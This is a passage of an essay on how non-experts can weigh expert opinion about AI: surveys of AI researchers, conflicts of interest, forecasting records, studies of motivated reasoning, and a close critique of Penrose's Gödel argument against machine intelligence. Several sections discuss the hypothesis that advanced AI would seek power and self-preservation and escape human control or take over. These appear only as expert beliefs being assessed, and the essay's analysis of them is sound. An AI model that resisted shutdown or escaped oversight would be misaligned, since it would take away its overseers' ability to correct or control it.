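Goldman's first source has limited use for someone who has read only one popular book, because they have not seen how the other side would reply. A debate is better, but both sides at the Munk Debate had answers ready, and most of the audience could not tell which were good.

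A reader can at least ask whether the experts know each other's arguments. According to Goldman, a full expert knows a lot about the questions in a field and about the evidence and arguments that others have offered. In the dispute about AI, many people with excellent credentials know only part of this. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in AI, two thirds of them academic researchers, and asked how well they knew several ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give a system reason to seek power and survival, which is the fourth step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, as had 70% of the academics. The summary at the top of Field's paper is misleading because it gives 21% as the share who had heard of the idea, when 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

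An eminent AI researcher who dismisses the fear of a takeover may therefore never have studied the main argument for it. The AI safety researchers in the survey, though, knew somewhat less than their colleagues about technical topics in machine learning. A reader who wants to know both how today's systems work and whether future systems would resist human control may need two different experts. The same caution applies to experts in other fields, such as Penrose, whose distinction in mathematics and physics does not make him an authority on the brain.

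Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), only 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. This could be because the research is convincing, or because people who were already worried are more likely to read it.

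Respondents who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was modest (−0.23) and accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People can also know the idea without knowing the term. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most barely knew the term.

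### Counting AI experts

In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Some people must have agreed with both, which is reasonable, because a danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated. But a journalist could report either figure alone as what experts believe, and readers would get a very different impression from each.

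The result also depends on who counts as an expert. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.6 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among people in industry. Safety researchers have spent the most time on the question, but few people choose that career unless they already think AI is dangerous, so their shared view is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey also included only about ten of them, and most had taken part in the fellowship that funded it. Selection affects the industry figure too, because someone who thought the work might kill everyone would be less likely to take the job.

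About 10% of the people Field contacted replied. If those who cared about AI safety were more likely to reply, the survey overstates concern among AI experts. Field also ran it before the advances of 2026. At the time, 42% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined in the survey as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about, and some of them have probably changed their minds since.

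Most lay readers see two people arguing on television but never see a survey of experts. According to The Narwhal's *We're Easily Confused About What Experts Really Think, New Research Shows*, the psychologist Derek Koehler found that seeing individual experts disagree can make people overestimate the disagreement in a field. AI experts do disagree widely about the danger, but a debate with two speakers on each side would look the same whether experts were split 50 to 50 or 95 to 5.

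### Who gains from being believed

A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than anything else on Goldman's list, and those interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows no medicine can still see why that difference is a reason for caution.

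Judging experts by what they stand to gain works best when one has something to gain and the other does not. In the dispute about AI, nearly everybody has something to gain. Executives own shares in companies that are worth more if investors expect AI to become very powerful. Chip makers will sell more if governments do not slow AI down. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell and an institute that depends on donors who share their fears. LeCun, who has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta and founded a company to develop an alternative. Academics need grants and attention, and may get more of both by taking a strong position.

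These interests are real, but they often came after the beliefs. Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before the book, and LeCun was criticising language models while Meta was spending heavily on them. People tend to work on what they already think is important, so an interest may result from a belief rather than cause it. A reader who dismissed everyone with something to gain would have hardly anyone left to listen to.

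A warning is more informative when the person giving it has given something up. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. A person who leaves a good job to issue a warning probably believes it, although Hinton was 75 and may have been ready to retire anyway. A sincere warning can still be wrong, so the reader also has to ask whether the person is in a position to know.

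### The record of AI forecasts

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether the astronomer was right. If somebody keeps making such predictions correctly, a novice can conclude that they know something, even without understanding how they do it.

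AI forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later, hospitals still had trouble finding enough radiologists.

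Some predictions have underestimated AI progress. In January 2022, Yann LeCun said that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves along when somebody pushes the table. By the end of that year, chatbots could answer the question correctly. LeCun could reply that a correct answer is not real understanding, so even a failed prediction may leave room for dispute. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave AI an average chance of 8.6% of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025.

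A few famous mistakes are a poor guide to who is reliable, because people mostly remember the mistakes of those they disagree with. Famous successes can also mislead, because some are luck. If 1,000 commentators each answered five yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right, and those 31 would be the ones invited to speak. Vague predictions, such as that AI will "change everything", can't be proved wrong. A better guide is a record of many published forecasts with dates and probabilities, because readers can count the misses as well as the successes.

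Even an excellent track record may be on the wrong question. A forecaster who has correctly predicted the test scores of AI systems for five years clearly knows something about the pace of progress, but that doesn't show that they know whether a superintelligence would turn against us, and nobody has a track record on that question.

### What experts thought in late 2026

By late 2026, fast progress had changed some minds. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would probably match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil expected slower progress, giving about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and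 a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which will be slowly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They also want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

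These experts disagree about dates and consequences, but all of them expect AI to become much more capable. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among allies would be. Kapoor and Narayanan are known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI in their book *AI Snake Oil*, so they are unlikely to be repeating what enthusiasts say. They may still rely on some of the same evidence as the enthusiasts, such as test results, so they are not fully independent.

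A lay reader can be fairly confident that AI will continue to improve. It is much harder to judge from experts' opinions whether AI will escape human control, because the experts disagree.

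## Whether fear and hope distort the judgement

When experts disagree, readers have more room to believe what they want. Motivated reasoning means accepting or rejecting an argument because of what one wants to be true, and each side of the AI dispute accuses the other of it. Some say people accept claims about AI's limits because they find them comforting, while others say people accept arguments about its risks because they are frightened or because their friends accept them.

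### Turing's "heads in the sand" objection

The accusation that people deny machine intelligence for comfort goes back at least to Turing (1950). One of the objections to thinking machines that he answered, which he called "Heads in the Sand", holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. Turing noted that people seldom put it so openly, but thought it affected most of those who considered the matter. He suggested that we like to think humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer them to be necessarily superior, because they could then never lose their "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do.

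Turing did not think the objection needed refuting. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, and that perhaps people should look for it in the transmigration of souls. The joke is fair, because dreading a prospect is no evidence against it. The next objection on his list used Gödel's theorem and similar results to argue that machines have limits that humans lack. Anyone who dreaded thinking machines would have welcomed this argument too, but Turing said it could not be dismissed "quite so lightly" and gave reasons for rejecting it.

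The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar diagnosis in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He wrote that some scientists and philosophers find strong AI, which he described as the idea that a computer could be conscious, beautiful, and others find it repellent. Some of those who find it repellent "would dearly love to see a principled, scientific argument" against it, and Penrose had set out to provide one. Dennett was describing scientists and philosophers, but many people who bought Penrose's book may have felt the same. He did not count their wish against the argument. He objected to one of its steps, and the merit of that objection does not depend on whether people liked Penrose's conclusion.

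### What follows from a comforting motive

The charge against people who accept limit claims has four steps:

1. Many people would like machines to be unable to match or replace them.
2. People check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion.
3. Limit claims therefore win more acceptance than their evidence deserves.
4. Limit claims are therefore probably wrong.

The first three steps are psychological claims that experiments can test. The last step does not follow from them. A patient who longs to hear that a lump is harmless may believe the doctor too quickly, but that does not make the lump more likely to be cancer.

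A motive does matter in other ways. People who accept a claim only because they like it add no evidence for it, just like followers who repeat whatever an expert says. A motive also affects how far readers can trust their own checking. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the arguments a reader meets are sound, and that the reader never rejects a sound one. The reader finds the mistake in 80% of the unsound arguments with unwelcome conclusions, but in only 40% of those with welcome conclusions. If the reader has looked for a mistake and found none, the chance that the argument is sound is

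0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83% for an unwelcome conclusion, and

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 63% for a welcome one.

The reader should be less confident in the welcome argument, but still more confident than before checking it.

Not everyone finds claims about AI's limits comforting. A person with an incurable disease may hope that AI will find a treatment, and an investor in AI companies may hope that it will do nearly everything. Doubt about machine intelligence can also arise without fear. Turing suggested that people have seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else, and so conclude that machines must be like that. He thought they were generalizing from too few kinds of machine, a mistake that someone who would love to own a thinking machine could also make.

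People who accuse others of judging by fear or hope have wishes too. Turing described the "heads in the sand" objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, said Turing intended the paper less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as propaganda. Turing wanted people to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. If a motive were enough to refute an argument, Turing's argument would fail along with those of his critics.

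### The same charge against risk arguments

People who accept risk arguments face a similar charge. A frightened person may look for reasons to be afraid, a story about the end of the world is more exciting than one about slow progress, and someone whose friends all fear AI may find it awkward to disagree. These influences may lead someone to accept the risk arguments, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

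Group loyalty is hard to tell from ordinary reasoning, even among experts. Field found that the AI experts in his survey tended to hold one of two world views. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want artificial general intelligence sooner, while those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to put safety first and to expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. We would expect these clusters if experts adopted their colleagues' opinions, but also if each expert reasoned alone, because a person who believes that AI will stay under control has little reason to delay it.

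Fear might also explain why people reject risk arguments. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They add that the AI safety community is unusual in its ability to engage with messages about extinction, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of it.

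Explaining disagreement by dread of death flatters people who already accept the argument, since it treats disagreement as a kind of weakness. The evidence for this explanation is also doubtful. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves mention a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though it was full of death. They reply that nuclear war was close to people's experience, because many viewers remembered bombed cities. That is plausible, but if experience explains how people respond, there is no need to appeal to dread of death.

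If fear can make people either accept or reject a risk argument, then either reaction can be attributed to fear. To be useful, the theory that fear distorts judgement would have to predict who will react in which way. Without such a prediction, believers can always say that sceptics are in denial, and sceptics that believers have panicked.

### Do people feel that AI threatens human uniqueness?

There is some evidence for the motive Turing described. When the program AlphaGo was beating the best human players of the board game Go, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing the news often seemed defensive and brought up what AI could not yet do. They suspected that people would change their idea of what makes us human in order to stay ahead of machines.

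*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) tests whether reading about AI changes which traits people consider essential to being human. The researchers listed ten traits that humans share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people roughly confirmed this grouping. About 800 others then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than those who read about trees did. In a further experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

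Santoro and Monin had also expected people to play down logic and the other traits shared with machines in their view of humanity, but this did not happen. Santoro and Monin note in their summary that they collected the data in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous, so people who now use AI every day might respond differently.

The results are consistent with a wish to feel special, but they also have a simpler explanation. People who have just read about clever machines may take "essential to being human" to mean "what separates us from machines", which would make personality a sensible answer. The experiments also did not measure whether participants believed any claim about AI. A person can decide that love matters more than logic and still expect AI to become better than us at logic, or to take over.

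Studies of art are closer to a test of bias. In *Defending humankind* (2023), people liked the same artwork less and found it less creative when they thought AI had made it. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. In *Moving the Goal Posts*, people judging a sculpture made by a human put more weight on criteria that hardly apply to AI if they had first judged one made by AI. Both results look defensive, but we often care who made a work of art and why, which is why a perfect forgery is worth less than the original. Rating a proof or an experiment by who would be pleased with it is harder to defend.

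People also do not always defend human uniqueness when it is threatened, and some may come to doubt it. PsyPost reports experiments in which watching an emotional, dancing robot led people to see other people as less human. The effect reversed when the robot supposedly had superhuman powers such as X-ray vision, perhaps because nobody could mistake it for a human. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, pilyoung summarises another study, in which people who had encountered ChatGPT began to question whether the human mind is unique in what it can do and even in what it can feel.

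### The same numbers with different labels

The best evidence that attitudes to AI distort judgement comes from two experiments by Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*. They measured how 1,692 Germans felt about AI, then showed them a small table of invented survey results. In one version, 348 people were satisfied with how clerks had handled their parking permits and 98 were not, while 202 were satisfied with an AI system and 41 were not. The clerks had more satisfied customers, but a larger share of the AI's customers were satisfied, 83% against 78%. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, or with the neutral labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", and everyone had to say which of the two did better.

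With neutral labels, people's attitudes to AI made no difference to their answers. With the real labels, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels, and people whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. Enthusiasts tended to misread the table when the clerks had done better, and critics tended to misread it when the AI had.

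In a second experiment with 2,464 people, Hemesath and Tepe found much the same for the safety of self-driving cars. When the table compared psychiatrists with AI at predicting which prisoners would reoffend, people did worse if the right answer was unwelcome, but no better if it was welcome. Support for stricter AI regulation had a weaker and less consistent effect, so the bias seems to come more from people's feelings about AI than from their views on policy.

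Participants got the parking question right only 52% of the time, with just two answers to choose from. Many of them were probably guessing based on their opinion of AI. Readers of popular accounts who cannot follow a technical argument are in much the same position. But an opinion of AI is partly an expectation. Someone who thinks AI makes many mistakes may expect it to lose and pick that answer too quickly, without wanting it to lose. The experiments therefore show that people misread evidence to fit their attitudes, but not that their wishes cause the misreading.

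*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) reports a similar pattern in how people judge written arguments. Participants who doubted that AI can think tended to overrate the reasoning in human texts, while those who believed it can think tended to overrate the reasoning in AI texts and criticize the human ones. Neutral participants were generally better at seeing the strengths and weaknesses of both.

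### Unwelcome forecasts

Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, tried to vary how welcome a forecast was. In one experiment, 639 Americans rated their agreement with four predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. The neutral version of one prediction was that by 2080 computers would be far more capable than humans in every way. The pleasant version added that this would let them solve problems such as world hunger, and the unpleasant version added that it would let them govern humans. Average agreement with the four predictions was 4.16 for the neutral versions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones.

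Meikle took this as evidence of motivated reasoning. However, the added words also change the prediction. Computers that are more capable than us and govern us cannot be more likely than computers that are merely more capable, so people should agree less with the longer claim even if they don't mind who governs them. The pleasant additions did not lower agreement, but perhaps people thought capable computers were more likely to help feed the hungry than to rule.

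In another of Meikle's experiments, 802 people chose estimates of how intelligent computers are now and how fast they are improving, then saw what those estimates implied for 50 years' time. People who had compared computers with humans agreed with the result slightly less (4.29) than people who had compared them with chimpanzees (4.54). The gap was wider among those who had chosen the fastest growth (4.31 against 4.89). Pride may explain this, but it is also reasonable to suspect that one's guess about the growth rate was wrong if it implies that computers will be 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

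If people generally denied unwelcome progress, they should also expect powerful AI later than experts do. Meikle predicted this but found the opposite. The median member of the public gave a 50% chance that machines could do most human jobs by 2040, compared with 2045 for experts in an earlier survey. The comparison is rough because the surveys were several years apart, but it doesn't support the idea that the public was in denial.

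People seem to expect AI to affect others more than themselves. Auto Remarketing's *Phoenix Center study* reports that nearly three in four American workers expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but only about one in three expected a major impact on themselves. Workers who expected less impact on themselves may have been comforting themselves, or they may have had safer jobs. If the comfort came from familiarity, workers who use AI a lot should have been the least worried about their own jobs, but according to the headline they were the most likely to expect AI to threaten their jobs. They may also have had the jobs that AI was most likely to change.

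### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments randomly varied how welcome a claim about AI's limits or an argument about its risks was while keeping the evidence the same. Researchers could do this with one report of a test that AI systems had failed. Half of the participants would read that AI can't escape human control without the missing ability, which makes the failure good news. The other half would read that AI can't cure a common cancer without it, which makes the failure bad news. Everyone would then rate how strongly the report supports the conclusion that AI lacks the ability.

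The researchers should also plant a serious mistake in half of the reports, such as a task that no human could have done either. If wishes distort judgement, fewer people should notice the mistake when the failure is good news. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in how many notice it, the researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 392

people for each version of the flawed report. They could test risk arguments in the same way, by planting a mistake in an argument for a takeover and telling only some participants that their political allies accept it.

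Researchers should ask readers how likely they think a claim is to be true, as well as whether they accept it, because a person can set a higher standard for acting on a claim without being biased about whether it is true. For example, someone who hears that a result means they can stop worrying about an AI takeover has good reason to demand more proof, since relaxing too soon could be disastrous.

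## Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem and its popular readers

In 1989 Roger Penrose, a professor of mathematics at Oxford, published *The Emperor's New Mind*, which used Gödel's theorem in logic to argue that no computer can match human thought. The book appealed to readers who hoped for a scientific reason to believe this, and it soon became a bestseller despite its long chapters on quantum mechanics and cosmology. Time's *Those Computers Are Dummies* reports that Penrose knew so little about his earnings that he asked his editor whether they would cover a few thousand pounds for a new car. Publishers Weekly's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1991) lists a first printing of 75,000 copies for the paperback. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose answered objections and added a new argument.

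The Oxford philosopher John Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961. Lucas seems to have concluded that the mind is mysterious, whereas Penrose concluded that the brain uses some undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. In *Penrose is Wrong*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995) objects that this physics has almost no plausibility apart from the supposed failure of computers to explain the mind. Penrose says he has other reasons for the physics, but he was willing, for the sake of discussion, to rest his case on the logic. A reader can therefore check whether the argument from logic works before considering the quantum mechanics.

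### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer could check any proof written in it. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic.

Gödel gave each formula and each proof a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. For any such system F, he could then construct a sentence, G(F), that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G(F). If F did contain a proof of G(F), then G(F) would be false. A calculation within F could also confirm that the proof exists, which would prove the opposite of G(F) and make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true.

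In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose uses a version of the argument that goes back to Alan Turing and is short enough to check in full. He numbers all the computer programs that take a whole number as input and writes C(q, n) for the run of program q on the number n. Some of these runs stop and others go on forever. He then supposes that a program A checks for runs that go on forever. If A stops when given q and n, then C(q, n) never stops, but A may fail to give an answer.

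1. If we give A the same number twice, its run depends on only one number. This version of A is therefore somewhere on our list, say as program k, so A(n, n) is the same run as C(k, n).
2. If n is k, then A(k, k) is the same run as C(k, k).
3. If that run stopped, A would be signalling that it never stops. A is never wrong, so the run does not stop.
4. We now know that C(k, k) never stops, but A will never tell us so.

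Both versions have a condition. F must be consistent, and A must never be wrong.

### The step from the theorem to the mind

Penrose's basic argument, which he calls the "bare" one, goes like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method mathematicians use to find out what is true.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F).
3. Mathematicians can see that G(F) is true.
4. So F does not capture all their methods.

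The argument applies to any formal system F, and for every program that prints theorems there is a formal system that proves the same ones. So if the argument works, no program can do everything mathematicians do.

The problem is in the third step, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G(F) is true. To see that G(F) is true, mathematicians also have to know that F is consistent. In *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) asks what we should expect if our own reasoning were a consistent system F. F could not prove G(F) or, by Gödel's second theorem, its own consistency. It could prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", because Gödel's reasoning is ordinary mathematics. So the mathematician has no advantage over the machine without some further way of telling that F is consistent.

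Mathematicians sometimes have good reasons to think a system is consistent. Most are confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are, since those axioms seem plainly true of the counting numbers. But such confidence can be misplaced. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for mathematics, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Anyone who had trusted Frege's system and applied Penrose's third step to it would have wrongly concluded that its Gödel sentence was true.

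The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995), in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, found a related confusion in Lucas's version. A mathematician may well be sure that mathematicians' methods are consistent, in the everyday sense, and still have no idea whether the sentence that Gödel's theorem concerns is true. That sentence is an enormously complicated statement about numbers, derived from a complete description of F, and the mathematician would not recognise it as a description of their own methods.

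### McCarthy's imaginary conversation

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, made the same objection in *Review of Penrose book* (McCarthy, 1989) through a humorous imagined conversation between Penrose and a mathematics program. Penrose asks the program which logical system it uses and promises to find a true sentence that it can't prove. The program makes him the same offer. When Penrose answers that he doesn't use a fixed system, the program says it can use any system he likes, although it has a favourite, and asks whether he would like a manual. It also compares his offer to a contest to name the largest number, with the program having to go first.

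The second player always wins that contest by adding one, but this doesn't mean the second player knows more numbers. Likewise, anyone who is told which system the other side uses can write down its Gödel sentence, and McCarthy says a program can do this in one line of code. The researcher Shankar had already used a theorem-proving program to prove a version of Gödel's theorem in 1986.

Penrose has a better answer than the one McCarthy gives him. Even a program that switches between systems is still one program. Everything it would ever assert by itself corresponds to some larger formal system, which has a Gödel sentence too. This is correct, but the larger system would include all the program's rules for choosing and changing systems, and it is even less clear that a human could see that such a system was consistent. Jon Doyle (1990), in *Roger Penrose's The Emperor's New Mind*, adds that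 learning may change mathematicians' own methods, perhaps by rules a computer could follow. By the time they have understood the Gödel sentence for the system they were using, they may be using a different one.

The conversation then gets much harder to follow. Once we accept G(F), we can add it to F as an axiom. The new system has its own Gödel sentence, which we can also add, and so on forever. We can then combine the results of infinitely many steps and start again. Logicians label the later stages with infinite numbers called ordinals. McCarthy's Penrose objects that no program can list all the stages that matter. The program replies that it will trust each new system as far as it trusts the label for that stage.

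In *Another try at review of Penrose for Reason*, McCarthy (1990) wrote another version for the magazine *Reason* and put the logical jargon in italics to show where a rigorous argument becomes technical. He also said without jargon that a person can go on strengthening a system forever, "but so can a computer program". A reader who doesn't know logic can follow the joke up to the italics but must take the rest on trust. The missing knowledge of consistency comes up well before the italics, so this reader can follow that part.

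McCarthy claimed only to have refuted an argument that computer programs could not, in principle, prove very hard theorems without help. The programs of 1989 could not do this, and he did not say he had shown that computers could equal mathematicians.

### Programs that nobody understands

Penrose is more careful in *Shadows of the Mind*, where he concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm". An algorithm is a procedure that a computer could follow, and it is sound if everything it proves is true. Chalmers thinks this conclusion is correct, and McDermott calls it correct but harmless. A mathematician's brain could still run a sound algorithm that nobody can know is sound, or one that sometimes makes mistakes, so Penrose has to rule out both possibilities.

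Against the first possibility, he argues that we can break a formal system down into axioms and rules, and that we would see that the axioms were true. If we could not see that one of the rules was valid, it would be a strange coincidence if that rule always gave results that we could justify in other ways.

Putnam answers Penrose by imagining a program whose printout is as thick as the New York telephone book. We could read any line of it and still be unable to tell whether the program would produce only correct proofs. Penrose considered programs simple enough to grasp fully and programs too long to write down, but Putnam says he overlooked those in between. Chalmers adds that a simulation of a brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert it into one, but the "rules" might then be as complicated as the brain.

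In 1994 readers had to imagine a program whose workings nobody could read as a list of reasons. Today many readers use one, because nobody can read a language model's numbers that way. This makes the case that Penrose overlooked seem quite ordinary, though it does not show that the brain works in the same way.

Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics in the journal *Psyche*, accepted that an algorithm of this kind was logically possible but thought it very unlikely. He argued that our remote ancestors had no use for advanced set theory, so natural selection would not have given them an algorithm for it. He thought it more likely that evolution had favoured a general ability to understand, which he believed no computer could have.

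Dennett had suggested a different explanation in his review of the first book. The best chess programs checkmate nearly everyone they play, but they have no practical algorithm guaranteed to produce checkmate, since following every possible game to its end would take far too long. They run algorithms for playing legal chess that happen to be very good at winning. Dennett argues that the brain may likewise run algorithms for staying alive that happen to be very good, though not perfect, at recognising mathematical truth. If so, the lack of an algorithm certain to find the truth would not show whether mathematicians use algorithms. Readers who know nothing about logic can follow this comparison, and it seems a strong objection.

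Penrose also argued that the makers of an intelligent robot would know the procedure that produced it, even if they could not understand the finished program. They could in principle use the procedure to work out everything that such robots would firmly assert, and Gödel's theorem would apply to those assertions. But people can know exactly how they trained a system without knowing that it will never assert something false.

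### Mathematicians' mistakes

The second possibility is that mathematicians use a fallible algorithm. McDermott thinks nobody in their right mind would suppose that they use a sound one, because they make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. The theorem turned out to be true, but his proof contained a false step, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them exposed the error.

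Penrose replied that such errors are correctable, and that he was writing about what mathematicians can see in principle. He warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse.

The warning seems exaggerated, because people can have excellent reasons to trust each result without being certain that all of them are right. Suppose that a mathematician accepts 10,000 theorems, each with an independent 99.99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is

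0.9999^10,000 ≈ 37%.

The mathematician should be nearly certain of each theorem but still expect that at least one of the 10,000 is probably false. Engineers could rely on these theorems quite safely, but Penrose's third step requires certainty about all of them together. His idealised mathematician, who eventually corrects every error, would have that certainty. But, as Putnam points out, finding the program that a real brain runs is very different from finding one for an ideal mathematician.

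The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, found a number of mistakes in *Shadows of the Mind*. For example, Penrose wrote that a consistent system stays consistent if we add either its Gödel sentence or the denial of that sentence. This is true of the denial, but adding the Gödel sentence can make a consistent system inconsistent. If we add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to ordinary arithmetic, the new system is consistent, because arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the axiom. But if we then add the new system's Gödel sentence, we can derive that arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the axiom.

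Only a reader with training in logic would notice a mistake like this. Penrose accepted Feferman's technical corrections and had already changed the most important passage in later printings. Both thought the main argument survived the corrections, although Feferman was not persuaded by it and noted that Gödel's own conclusion was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are problems about whole-number equations that nobody can ever solve. Penrose needs the first alternative to be true, but Gödel's theorem does not rule out the second.

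### The second argument

The new argument in *Shadows of the Mind* does not ask us to look at F and see that it is consistent. In a simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all my methods of mathematical proof.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. If I add the true statement "I am F", the larger system F′ is sound too.
3. So G(F′), the Gödel sentence of the larger system, is true.
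4. F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true, using only F and the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers found this argument much more challenging than the first. He eventually traced the fault to the second step, where the reasoner is certain that its own methods are sound. To show that this certainty causes trouble by itself, he used a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S".

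1. If I believed S, I would notice that I believed it.
2. I would also believe what S states, that I do not believe it. My beliefs would then contradict each other.
3. I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, so I conclude that I do not believe S.
4. But that is exactly what S states. I have now concluded that S is true, so I believe it, and my beliefs contradict each other after all.

This reasoning doesn't depend on any assumption about computers, so it would apply equally to a soul or a quantum brain that was certain of its own consistency. Chalmers concludes that Penrose rejected the wrong assumption, and that we may be sound but can't know it for certain.

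Penrose replied that his argument needs only what he calls P-sentences, each of which states that a particular computation never stops. "I do not believe S" is not a P-sentence. He describes an imaginary reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and no false ones, and can trust its own assertions without contradiction. Turing's theorem shows that no computer could be this reasoner, and Gödel's shows that a computer that could prove its own P-sentences reliable would be inconsistent.

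The reply shows that certainty about one's own soundness need not lead to a contradiction. But the imaginary reasoner is always right only because Penrose defined it that way. He still has to show that human mathematicians can be *certain* their methods never lead to a false P-sentence. If they are only very confident, they could be computers, because a program can also treat its own consistency as very likely, even though Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent program from proving it.

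Penrose complained, with some justification, that only Chalmers among the nine critics had discussed this argument. A reader who assumed that all nine had rejected it would be wrong about the other eight.

### What reviewers told the public

Most people who heard of Penrose's argument probably never reached P-sentences. Many would have read about it in a magazine or newspaper, which often left out the condition that F must be consistent. Time told its readers that every mathematical system contains propositions that are "obviously true" but impossible to prove within its rules. This omits the condition and makes the third step look easy, since nobody needs an argument to see what is obvious. Time also quoted Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, who said that Penrose was "just plain wrong", and the psychologist David Rumelhart, who said that Penrose defined intelligence too narrowly, but readers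 couldn't learn from either remark which step of the argument fails.

A scientist could miss the condition too. The biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed the first book for The New York Review of Books in March 1990. He called its account of Gödel's theorem the clearest he had come across, but left out the condition when he restated the theorem. He predicted that the people who liked the book best would be those who didn't understand it. He also said he was reasonably sure he had missed the point of some chapters, and that after working through the mathematics of fractals he was too exhausted, or too lazy, to ask what it had to do with minds.

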